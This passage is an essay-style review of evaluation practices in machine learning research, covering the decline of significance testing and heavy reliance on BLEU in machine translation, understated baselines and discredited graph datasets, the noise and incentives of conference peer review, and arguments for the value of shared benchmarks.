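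In machine translation, by contrast, significance testing became less common. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, all of which compared at least two translation systems. The share that tested whether the difference between scores was statistically significant peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply from 2016. The decline has probably lasted. Of 345 translation papers from two of the same conferences between 2020 and 2023, at least 40, about 12%, used the field's usual test, according to *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024). That count leaves out other kinds of test, but it is far below 65%.

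Marie and colleagues do not explain the fall. It coincided with the field's switch to neural networks, which led researchers away from Moses, an older toolkit with a built-in significance test. That may be part of the reason, though nobody seems to have checked.

Significance testing, the habit that was lost, took little effort and was useful. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in the output of a strong Japanese-to-English system with a single word-piece repeated 10,000 times. BLEU, the standard score for translations, dropped from 25.5 to 18.7, a gap most authors would call enormous. The significance test found no reliable difference, which was correct because the two outputs differed in only one sentence.

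Newer papers also rarely use statistics. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, a lower share than one would expect from papers that introduce measuring tools.

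Reporting error bars and running statistical tests have turned out to be very different habits. An author can report scores of 81.0 ± 0.9 and 80.2 ± 1.1 and still set the first in bold, while a statistical test may leave no clear winner.

### Which score authors report, and how they compute it

BLEU scores a machine translation by the words and short phrases it shares with a human translation, so a good translation that uses different words can score badly. Researchers had described such limits by 2006. Marie and colleagues counted at least 108 new metrics proposed in the decade they studied, all with evidence that they matched human judgement more closely than BLEU. Outside the papers that proposed them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences surveyed, and only two appeared in more than two papers.

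Of the papers counted, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% evaluated quality with BLEU alone, without any other metric or human evaluation. That share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, so the field was relying more heavily on BLEU after more than a decade of complaints.

Ranking systems by BLEU can put the wrong one first. In a 2020 contest for Japanese-to-English translation, a system called NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than one from Tohoku University and its partners, a statistically significant lead. Human judges ranked the Tohoku system first. It also scored very slightly higher on chrF, a metric that compares strings of letters instead of words.

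The share of papers using BLEU has not changed since 2020. Of the 345 papers from 2020 to 2023, 341 used it, which is again 98.8%. The main alternative is COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. It appeared in 36 of the papers, or 10.4%, and learned metrics as a whole appeared in fewer than a quarter.

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more positive picture, reporting that almost 1,000 papers had used COMET by 2024. This figure and the 10.4% can both be right, because the 10.4% is a share of the papers at two selective conferences, while the 1,000 is a total for the whole literature, with no count of the translation papers that did not use COMET. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes BLEU as the main metric of virtually all translation papers "until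 recently", which may mean that the balance has shifted since 2023. However, that description is an impression rather than a count, and the paper's own experiments still include BLEU.

Translation researchers did change how they compute BLEU. The unreported choices that skew its scores include whether to convert capitals to lower case and how to split text into words. Marie and colleagues scored the same Chinese-to-English output in six ways and got results from 36.6 to 39.5. In 2018 Matt Post released SacreBLEU, a program that standardises these choices and prints a short signature recording them. By 2020 its use was growing, but Marie and colleagues still judged it far from widely adopted. In the 345 papers from 2020 to 2023, 183 referred to it, or 53%. (Why it and similar tools spread is a question for a later section.)

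This change has a rough control group, which is rare in this literature. Researchers who work on other kinds of text generation, such as summaries and dialogue, also use BLEU. For *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) read 110 papers from 2023. Among those that used BLEU, 63.6% gave no details of how it was computed, compared with about 36% of the translation papers. The two sets of papers overlapped in years, but Post's complaint and tool came from the translation community. The difference fits the idea that a critique with a tool attached changed translation researchers' habits. It doesn't prove it, because the two teams had different standards for what counts as a detail, and the translation team accepted any reference to a known tool.

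Careless reporting continued with the new metric, COMET. It exists in several versions whose scores are not comparable. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 50 (12%) did not name the version. They also found that COMET behaves oddly in ways BLEU does not, so researchers who replaced the flawed older metric with it had new precautions to learn. COMET gave blank translations an average of 0.335 on one English-to-German test, where a real system got 0.837, and occasionally rated a blank line above a real translation.

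Most authors do not say why they chose a metric. In the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues read, authors gave no reason for 76.9% of metric uses, and for another 10.3% they cited the metric's use in earlier work. They cited agreement with human judgement for only five of more than 600 uses.

### Rival methods and old datasets

Unfair comparisons are harder to count because the effort spent on baselines is mostly hidden. Király and colleagues instead checked whether papers included an up-to-date rival, and judged that 55% of the NeurIPS papers did. The reviewers disagreed about this question more than about most others, since there was no agreed list of the current best method for each purpose. They agreed more readily on whether papers included a comparison with naive guessing, which 91% lacked.

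Before 2015, machine translation researchers seldom copied competing systems' scores from earlier papers instead of running those systems themselves. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers included copied scores, according to Marie and colleagues. Copying saves money, and a system's developers probably tuned it better than a competitor would. But a copied score is comparable only if both teams used the same training data, test data and method of computing BLEU, and some researchers were still copying scores without using SacreBLEU in 2020.

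Ritzert used a database of thousands of results to check whether a method that appears as a baseline in one paper had already done better in another. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method already had a significantly better score on record when the paper came out. Of the understated results, 38.5% were off by so much that the better score would have closed at least half of the gap between the method and the best result.

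The 67.1% probably exaggerates the neglect, because it counts every paper with at least one such result, and papers contain about 30 results each on average. Of the individual results, 16.8% had a significantly better earlier score. Some of these are due to chance, because each result was compared with the best of many earlier reports and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. By a rough calculation, if ten earlier teams had run the same method equally well, chance alone would make at least one of their scores significantly better than the new one about one time in seven. Some of the better earlier scores may also reflect real differences in design between methods with the same name.

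Still, some cases are clearly more than luck. On a benchmark about small protein fragments, a simple network called GCN has the best score, although the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a much worse one for it. Understated results were less common on OGB, a collection of datasets with a public leaderboard where authors could easily look up rivals' scores. The leaderboard seems to have helped here, though critics tend to treat leaderboards as part of the problem.

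Texas, Cornell, Wisconsin and a few other small graph datasets, in which connected items often belong to different classes, have been popular since about 2020. Critics have shown that some are too small and leak test data into training. Worse, the connections hardly help, so scores on these datasets cannot show whether a graph method makes good use of the graph. Ritzert compared graph methods with a plain neural network that ignores the connections. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, the plain network's best known score beat every graph method in the paper.

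Researchers proposed better replacements in 2023. Yet of the 2025 conference papers that used any of five groups of datasets Ritzert tracked, 42.4% used the discredited group, and its share had grown. Over the same period, use of another old collection, from the Technical University of Dortmund, declined. So graph researchers can retire a dataset, but criticism alone did not make them do it in this case. The same field in which 80% of papers now report standard deviations reports many of them on data that can't answer the question. (Why authors concentrate on a few familiar datasets belongs with the discussion of rewards.)

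### Whether the test supports the claim

Counts of construct validity are newer and harder to interpret. Bean and colleagues found some evidence of validity in 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers. Most authors (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as those of harmlessness, were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied partly on items chosen for convenience.

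The bar for evidence was low, since an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want could count. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also covers only people who build benchmarks. More people run a model on somebody else's benchmark and then announce that the model "understands language", and nobody has counted how often they check. No earlier count used the same questions, so 53.4% could be a rise or a fall.

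Researchers who distrust automatic scores for generated text usually recommend asking people to judge it, and this related practice does show a trend. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from 9,172 papers at computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025 and used a majority vote of three language models to find those about long pieces of generated text. Their yearly totals are as follows.

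| Year | Papers on long generated text | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

Mei and colleagues found that more papers than ever used human judges, but the topic grew so quickly that their share fell by about a third in a year. Papers increasingly used a language model as the judge. The filter for finding human evaluations missed 3 in a check of 50 rejected papers, which is too few to explain the drop unless it missed many more in 2025 than before. The team also read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 closely. Only about half gave the judges' guidelines or explained why they chose the qualities to be judged, and hardly any reported statistical confidence or calculated in advance how many judgements they needed.

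### Which habits moved

Few of these teams asked the same question in two periods. The table lists the comparisons that are possible, from the clearest improvement to the clearest decline. The rows about general conferences compare ICML with NeurIPS and are the least reliable.

| Habit | Field | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | Graph learning | 36% (2017) | About 80% (since 2022) |
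| SacreBLEU | Translation | None before 2018 | 53% (2020–2023) |
| Error bars | General conferences | 35% (1999–2003) | 32% (2017) |
| Reliance on BLEU alone | Translation | 74% (2010–2020 as a whole) | 82% (2019–2020) |
| Formal tests between methods | General conferences | Roughly 15–37% (1999–2003, t-tests only) | 3% (2017) |
| Significance tests | Translation | 65% (2011) | At least 12% (2020–2023) |

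Both of the clear improvements take little effort and are easy for a reader to see, but low effort alone was not enough to change practice. A translation researcher can run a significance test in minutes, yet the share who did so fell sharply. Stating the random seed takes one line, but *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), a review of papers on search methods that imitate natural selection, found that seeds were among the details reported least often. Overall reporting in those papers improved a little, with the typical paper including 57% of the recommended details around 2020 and 66% in 2024.

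The two practices that spread, SacreBLEU and standard deviations, also leave a paper's claim to the best result intact. SacreBLEU changes both methods' scores together, and adding a standard deviation doesn't change which score is highest. A significance test, a well-tuned baseline or human evaluation can overturn that claim.

Part of this pattern may come from how people count. Readers can record only what appears in a paper, and Trosten points out that they can't see some of the worst practices, such as choosing the most flattering runs or datasets. Those practices could have become rarer or more common without changing the counts. Ritzert did measure one hidden practice, understating baselines, but the published figure combines all years, so it doesn't show whether the practice is becoming less common.

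The improvements are also hard to credit to the critics. Graph researchers may have started reporting standard deviations because of published complaints, because reviewers asked for them, or because their software began producing them automatically. No team compared the field with a similar one that had not been criticized. The closest comparison is between how machine translation researchers and other text-generation researchers report BLEU.

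The premise that critiques change little looks weaker over a longer period. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, looked at the 1990 international conference on programs that write text. None of its 25 papers tested a hypothesis quantitatively, and authors defended their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds. Today the field expects a structured experiment, although Reiter finds the quality uneven and says that reviewers often show little interest in it. The critics of the 1980s therefore got the experiments they asked for, and later critics want those experiments to be good. Most counts of experiment quality begin after 2010.

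## What do conference reviewers, employers and prestige reward?

Most machine learning research reaches readers through a few annual conferences with fixed deadlines. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 submissions to the 2027 meeting of ICLR, one of the largest. The 2023 meeting had 4,833 papers to review. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate that the reviews for the 2027 meeting took about 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

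At such a conference, three or four reviewers read each paper, score it and list its weaknesses. The authors usually have one or two weeks to reply. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR accepted about a third of the papers it reviewed in 2024 and 2025.

Reviewers are unpaid and, according to Rogers and Augenstein's *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020), have only a few hours for each paper. Organisers increasingly have to require authors to review. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology, and since April 2024 its shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, has required at least one author of every submission to volunteer as a reviewer. Some large laboratories responded by nominating the same senior author for all their papers, according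 to the service's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025). In January 2026 the service had 10,518 submissions and 8,633 reviewers. By May, submissions had risen to 17,087 but reviewers only to 10,636, so the organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewing and gave more reviews to authors with several submissions. These figures come from a letter to authors that preceded the service's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

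An author's career depends on these reviews. Rogers and Augenstein write that almost every hiring and grant committee expects publications at conferences with low acceptance rates, because members from outside the field cannot judge the papers themselves. They add that abandoning this signal would require a generation of "extremely brave" students willing to graduate without respectable publications.

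### The easiest merit to check

A reviewer can see in seconds whether a new method has the best score in the results table, but checking why it does is much harder. For example, if a paper attributes better translations to a new way of training, a reviewer who suspects that the baselines were weak would have to rerun them, which takes far longer than a few hours. A reviewer who doubts the explanation would have to think of another one and an experiment that could tell the two apart.

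Sociologist Bernard Koch, who wrote the history with Peterson, made a similar point in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). He said that on some tasks, perhaps five graduate students can read a paper and its code closely enough to judge the work in detail, and a benchmark score makes the contribution clear to everyone else.

Rogers and Augenstein explain the appeal of benchmark scores to reviewers with the psychological finding that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Reviewers have no agreed criteria for how good a paper is, especially when they must weigh incomplete experiments in one paper against a narrow topic in another. Asking whether a method beats the state of the art is easier because the answer is yes or no. Rogers and Augenstein also list other shortcuts, such as marking down simple methods, unfashionable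 topics and imperfect English.

They suspect that reviewers also look for obvious room for improvement in a paper. That would explain why short papers do worse, since they contain fewer experiments. EMNLP 2020, a leading language-processing conference, accepted 16.7% of short papers and 24.6% of long ones. But short papers may also be weaker on average.

### How often reviewers ask for records

In ACL-IJCNLP's *Reviewing Advice* (2021), the organisers wrote that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art, and told reviewers not to reject papers for this reason. ACL Rolling Review's current reviewer guidelines include the same rule, on the ground that state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a scientific contribution. In May 2026 its organisers added the rule to an optional program that checks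 draft reviews, which suggests that reviewers were still breaking it.

Authors complain about these shortcuts too. The peer review report of ACL (2023) gives "too simple" and "not SOTA" as examples of the type of problem authors reported most often. *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such shortcuts made up 24.3% of all reported problems. However, this figure combines many shortcuts, and most complaints came from authors with low scores, who had a reason to find fault.

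Purkayastha and colleagues also classified 500 passages from 2022 reviews that a language model had flagged as possible shortcuts. The most common shortcut was demanding extra experiments without a proper reason, followed by complaints about novelty and language. Complaints that a paper missed the state of the art were not in the top three. Reviewers may seldom object on this ground, or they may have learned not to write the objection down, since the guidelines already forbade it.

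The rules are also hard to apply. When two doctoral students with reviewing experience sorted passages using the official guidelines, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.52 after the team added explanations and examples. Ordinary reviewers, who have less time and get less guidance, are unlikely to apply the rules more consistently.

Reviewers may also want a particular metric, regardless of who has the highest score. Marie and colleagues found a 2017 conference review in which the reviewer was "rather suspicious" of a translation paper because it reported METEOR, a rival metric, and no BLEU scores. They say reviewers may also ask authors to drop other metrics. One review shows only that such reviewers exist, but authors cannot choose their reviewers. If one reviewer in five marks down papers that lack a familiar score, a paper with four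 reviewers has a 59% chance of getting at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁴).

A single low review can greatly reduce a paper's chance of acceptance. Arbuzov and colleagues studied ICLR papers that one reviewer scored well below the others. When that reviewer later raised the score, 53% of the papers were accepted, compared with 19% when the reviewer did not. Some of the gap must reflect correct objections that the authors could not answer. Still, authors who do not know who will review their paper have good reason to include a score on a familiar benchmark.

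The best evidence that reviewers don't strictly require record benchmark scores also comes from ACL's 2023 conference. Papers with less common kinds of contribution, such as greater efficiency, mostly had higher acceptance rates than ordinary engineering papers. The organisers had matched papers with reviewers by type of contribution, and 85% of reviews came from people who had expressed interest in that type. So reviewers will accept papers with other aims, at least when they are interested in that kind of work. The comparison does not show how reviewers treat a new method that was meant to set a record but narrowly missed.

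### What goes with acceptance at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can study what accepted papers have in common. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon et al., 2025) analysed 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025. The acceptance rate was 44% for papers that came with code or data and 33% for the rest. Among borderline papers, it was 35% when the reviewers' comments were mainly positive and 19% when they were mainly negative. Low-scoring and borderline papers did better when their authors replied to reviewers quickly and at length.

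Reviewers also rated the contribution of papers with more tables and equations more highly. Papers with more tables got higher ratings for new empirical findings but lower ratings for technical originality. These are all correlations, and strong results could explain several of them, since a team with a solid result has more to put in tables, less reason to hide its code and better answers for reviewers.

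Jung and colleagues did not measure benchmark scores. None of the ICLR analyses discussed here compares similar papers that did and did not set a record, which would directly test whether a record helps a paper get accepted. Koch and Peterson's judgement that a state-of-the-art result became necessary for acceptance fits the organisers' complaints, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### The same papers before two committees

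The organisers of NeurIPS have twice sent a set of papers to two independent committees to see how often the committees would agree. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) collects the results. The "chance" column below is a rough estimate of how often two committees would disagree if each accepted as many papers as the real committees did but chose them at random.

| Year | Papers judged twice | Opposite decisions | Opposite decisions by chance | Accepted papers that the other committee also accepted |
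|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 43 (25.9%) | About 39% | 50.6% |
| 2021 | 882 | 203 (23.0%) | About 35% | 49.4% |

The committees did much better than chance, mainly because they agreed on what to reject. In 2021 they both rejected 580 papers and both accepted 99. But each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. (Rogers and Augenstein write that the 2014 committees disagreed on 57% of papers. That cannot be right as a share of all papers, and looks like an early estimate of the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject.) Discussion among reviewers hardly increased agreement. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

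Whether the noise is growing depends on the stage of review. Arbuzov and colleagues used reviewers' first scores at ICLR to simulate the conference's decisions. In the simulation, ICLR rejected one in eight papers from the top tenth in quality in 2023 and one in four in 2027. Most of the increase in the last year came from the organisers' response to the growing number of submissions, which left each paper with fewer reviews and reviewers with four possible scores instead of six. Huang studied scores after discussion, up to 2025, and found no clear trend in how unstable decisions were. Both results can hold because reviewers of the same paper often move toward one another during discussion, which makes them look more consistent without necessarily making them more accurate.

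Lazier reviewers probably don't explain the noise. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured how long and specific reviews were and how closely they referred to the paper, and found no consistent decline across ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL's reviewing service. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise found that, up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. More papers had bunched near the cutoff, so the same amount of disagreement decided the outcome for more of them.

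This noise lowers the return on careful work. In the ICLR 2027 simulation, a paper in the top tenth was accepted about 75% of the time, and a paper at the cutoff 40% of the time. An author who could write two cutoff papers in the time needed for one excellent paper would therefore average slightly more acceptances by writing the two, 0.8 compared with about 0.75. Excellent papers also win awards, citations and job offers, but most of the extra work that critics ask for, such as tuning a baseline properly, would not turn an ordinary paper into a famous one.

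### How careless methods spread without anyone choosing them

The argument so far assumes that authors respond to incentives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that methods could get worse even if nobody responded to incentives. They simulated a population of laboratories that compete to publish. Some work carefully and others hastily, and none changes how it works.

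1. In each round, a laboratory may test a new idea. Careful work takes longer, so a laboratory with effort level e starts a new test with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e).
2. One idea in ten is true. A test detects a true idea with probability W, which is 0.8 in the example below. It wrongly confirms a false idea with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e), which falls as effort rises.
3. Laboratories earn credit for positive results. They occasionally repeat one another's tests, and a laboratory whose published result fails such a repeat pays a heavy penalty.
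4. After each round, one of the older laboratories closes. A laboratory with a lot of credit founds a new one, which copies the founder's way of working with small random changes.

The formulas show why hasty research has the advantage. Smaldino and McElreath's 2023 correction to the paper gives 75 as the high level of effort and 15 as the low level, which lead to the following results.

| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Hasty laboratory (e = 15) |
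|---|---|---|
| New ideas tested in 100 rounds | 62 | 76 |
| Chance of confirming a false idea | 5% | 20% |
| Positive results in 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as much, so its students are more likely to start laboratories of their own, and they take its habits with them. After many rounds, hasty work is normal, even though nobody has cheated or decided to work faster. When Smaldino and McElreath made replications a quarter and then half of all studies in the simulation, effort still declined, because the most successful laboratories were the ones that cut corners and avoided being caught.

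The simulation has held up reasonably well. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* rebuilt it without involving Smaldino and McElreath until a late stage. They later corrected a coding error that had kept laboratories from using their own replication rates, and reported that their conclusions were unaffected. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, states that the process requires only that there be more candidates than jobs and that hasty work can raise the measures used to choose among them.

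This would explain why critiques have so little effect. A critic can persuade one laboratory to run five seeds and tune its baselines for a week, but that laboratory then publishes less and trains fewer of the researchers who get hired. Smaldino and McElreath also found that statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, had not improved in the behavioural sciences in 60 years despite repeated warnings.

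New machine learning students learn from their advisers how much tuning a baseline "normally" gets, and those advisers published enough to be hired. Rapid growth probably spreads these habits faster, because a large share of the field is new at any time. In May 2026, 38% of submissions to ACL's reviewing service came from authors with no available publication record.

However, the simulation fits machine learning imperfectly. It assumes that hasty laboratories place more students, but does not show that this happens in machine learning. In the simulation, a false result earns full credit unless another laboratory repeats the test. In machine learning, other teams often try a promising method within months and drop it if it fails, although even frequent repeats did not stop careful work from declining in the simulation. The simulation also would not predict that most graph-learning papers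 would start reporting standard deviations. Readers can see standard deviations, but effort in the simulation is invisible, so the process probably applies best to work that readers cannot see, such as the hours spent on a rival's method.

### Prestige and the choice of dataset

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, and being at a famous university seems to help authors only a little. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, compared borderline papers that had the same reviewer scores. Papers with no author from the 25 top-ranked computer science institutions were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when an earlier online version had revealed who the authors were, and 0.2 points when none had. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the less prestigious authors were held to a higher standard, since their accepted papers did not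 later do better than the others.

Prestige has a larger influence on which datasets authors use to test their methods. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated dataset use was within each task. It is 0 if the papers on a task use all of its datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. In 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. For language tasks, the rise was smaller and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

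Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all the uses counted. Many of these datasets were made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 72% of uses involved a dataset from another task. Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.5% of papers using a dataset made for generating images. Researchers did build suitable datasets, but their colleagues used them less.

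Some concentration on a few datasets is useful, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge. Scores are comparable only if people use the same data, and few institutions can afford to build large datasets or have access to data such as self-driving car logs. But Koch also says in the interview that the reasons are partly social, since a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset and still need a famous one for the paper to look legitimate.

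In the 1970s the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that scientists compete for "scientific capital", meaning recognition from other scientists, which they can turn into jobs, money and influence over what counts as good work. In his account, the people who judge a scientist's work are also rivals and have little reason to be generous. A newcomer can follow the established rules, which brings modest but fairly predictable rewards, or try to change them, which brings rewards only if the attempt succeeds. Koch and colleagues use Bourdieu's term, calling benchmark performance "an important form of scientific capital". Even a rival who dislikes the researchers or doubts their theory has to accept that they set a record on ImageNet.

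In the 1980s, Richard Whitley, a British sociologist of science, described two ways researchers depend on one another. They may need their colleagues' results and tools to do their own work, and they need to convince colleagues that their problem matters. Both help explain why graph researchers kept using Texas, Cornell and similar datasets after critics had discredited them. An author who uses Cornell can compare a new method with dozens of published scores, and reviewers know roughly what a good score looks like. An author who uses one of the 2023 replacements may have to rerun every rival method and then persuade reviewers that the unfamiliar scores are meaningful. The replacement becomes convenient only after many others have adopted it, so each author has a reason to wait.

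Bourdieu's account also suggests why senior researchers put little pressure on the field to change. Those who could declare a dataset obsolete often built their reputations on it, and their former students still publish scores on it. This is an inference from the theory, and some senior researchers have pushed for change.

### What a critical paper earns its author

Rogers and Augenstein's own reviewers were disappointed that the paper proposed nothing new, and it appeared in *Findings*, a second tier that EMNLP had created that year for solid work without high expected impact. Rogers and Augenstein replied that the field lacked action more than ideas, and that reviewers who value only new ideas make it hard to publish research on reviewing. A search of ACL's archive had found only four conference papers on reviewing.

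Critics can also do well. Koch and colleagues won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2021 for their study of datasets, but in a new track for papers about data and benchmarks, where they did not compete with papers proposing new methods.

Awards are rare, and for most authors citations matter more. In a 2011 paper, the fisheries scientists Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn compared citations of seven high-profile papers in their field with citations of the published rebuttals. Other scientists cited the originals 17 times as often as the rebuttals, and the rebuttals did not change the originals' annual citation rate. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied citations of prominent findings, mostly in psychology and economics, that had failed to replicate. Only 12% of the citations made after the failure mentioned it.

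Neither count covers machine learning, where the figure could be higher or lower. Repeating an experiment is often cheaper there, so a method that fails should lose users faster. But results tables strongly favour the author of a new method. Anyone who works on the same task has to include the current record as a row and cite its source, whatever they think of it, but they don't have to cite the paper that explains why the comparison is unfair.

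Methods also attract citations by giving other researchers something to work on. Rogers and Augenstein point out that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, left plenty of room for small modifications, and that more than 150 studies had analysed or modified it within about two years. A critique of a benchmark typically gives researchers a reason to stop doing something, and those who stop don't usually write a paper about it that could cite the critique.

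Some critics have earned citations the way makers of successful methods do, by releasing something other researchers can use. Post's complaint about incomparable BLEU scores came with SacreBLEU, a tool that other translation researchers could use and name in their papers.

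## What do benchmarks do for the field that the critics' alternatives do not?

Many researchers keep using benchmarks because they find them useful, and some defenders concede nearly everything the critics say. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the complaints, from narrow research goals to the underpaid workers who label the data, and comments, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they still drove the field's progress.

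### What a shared test makes possible

In the early 1960s several American laboratories were working on programs to read handwritten characters. Each tested its method on its own samples, so outsiders could not tell which was best. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other groups' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it got 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters. The new handwriting may have been harder, so the lower score doesn't prove the first one wrong, but without common data nobody would have known how poorly the published figure predicted accuracy on other samples.

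Highleyman then offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that it was too incomplete to be a proper standard. Bledsoe, whose method had done so badly on the data, later used it himself, training on writing from 40 people and testing on writing from the other ten. This was probably the first documented use of a held-out test set.

The modern version of Highleyman's offer, which the Stanford statistician David Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility", is much faster. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) names three ingredients: shared data, shared code that others can rerun exactly, and challenges, or contests on a shared benchmark with a public leaderboard. He thinks research speeds up sharply only when a field has all three, and gives examples of what happens when one is missing.

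| Missing ingredient | What researchers cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Test their methods on the same cases | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | Build on one another's methods | The Netflix competition |
| Challenge | Agree on what counts as an improvement | Open-ended exploration of a dataset |

With all three, a student can download the best current method, change one part of it and know within a day whether the change helped. Under the older custom of publishing a description and some of the code, Donoho recalls, people who tried to repeat a result kept running into undocumented steps, and experienced researchers learned to distrust everyone else's findings. Small benchmarks also reduce the cost of taking part. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, appears in more than 15,000 papers by Hardt's account, and researchers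 often tried out a network design on it before paying to train a larger version on ImageNet. Funders without technical knowledge can also follow a rising score, and DARPA's programme managers had lacked such a measure.

Most of the critics' remedies, such as error bars, well-tuned baselines and narrower claims, would improve benchmarking without replacing it, because researchers would still compare methods on a common task. The real alternative is Hooker's controlled experiment, which, unlike a benchmark, can explain why a method works. But it is less useful to the field in other ways. Two schools that disagree about what matters will also disagree about which experiment to run, a funder cannot easily tell whether one explanation is an advance on another, and a newcomer has to understand a theory before adding to it.

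Donoho also makes a stronger claim that is harder to accept: these practices explain the field's recent progress more than deep learning itself does, and other methods might have done as well with the same investment. His evidence is mostly that fields with all three ingredients have moved fast. But those are also the fields whose problems a computer can score automatically, and such problems may be easier to make progress on. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point in a published reply to Donoho, comparing machine learning to "a massively parallel genetic algorithm" that concentrates on goals researchers can approach in small steps and ignores the others.

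Having all three does not guarantee progress. In an exchange reprinted in Gelman's *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman described a graph of "certified robustness", a measure of how well models withstand deliberately altered inputs. Paper after paper had set a new record on the standard datasets, yet the total gain over seven or eight years was small.

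Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, is more sympathetic to the system than to its statistical critics, and claims that nothing would have been built if the field had followed the rules of significance testing. A pull request is a programmer's proposal to change shared software, which other programmers try out and then accept or reject. Recht thinks machine learning papers are advertisements for such proposals. Readers who can run the code don't need ninety pages of robustness checks, so the only rule worth enforcing is that code, data and models be open.

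This is a good answer for methods that a reader can rerun on an ordinary machine. It is much weaker for models that cost as much to train as a university spends on research in a year. The claim that statistics would have stopped progress also looks too strong. In 2011, 65% of machine translation papers at the main conferences tested their results for statistical significance, and the field was still progressing.

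### Why reusing a test should have ruined it

A test score is a fair estimate of how a model will do on new data only if nobody used the test data to build the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the ideal as keeping the test set in a vault that researchers open once, at the end, but in practice researchers put test sets on the internet.

If 100 teams each design a model without looking at the test and score it once on the same 10,000 images, the luckiest model's score is unlikely to be more than about two points too high. This is because the error from luck grows no faster than roughly √(ln t / N) for t models and N images. But if each team can see the earlier scores and deliberately exploits them, the error can reach the ten points given by Dehghani and colleagues' formula. By this reasoning, most of the gains in a decade of ImageNet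 records could have come from overfitting to the test set.

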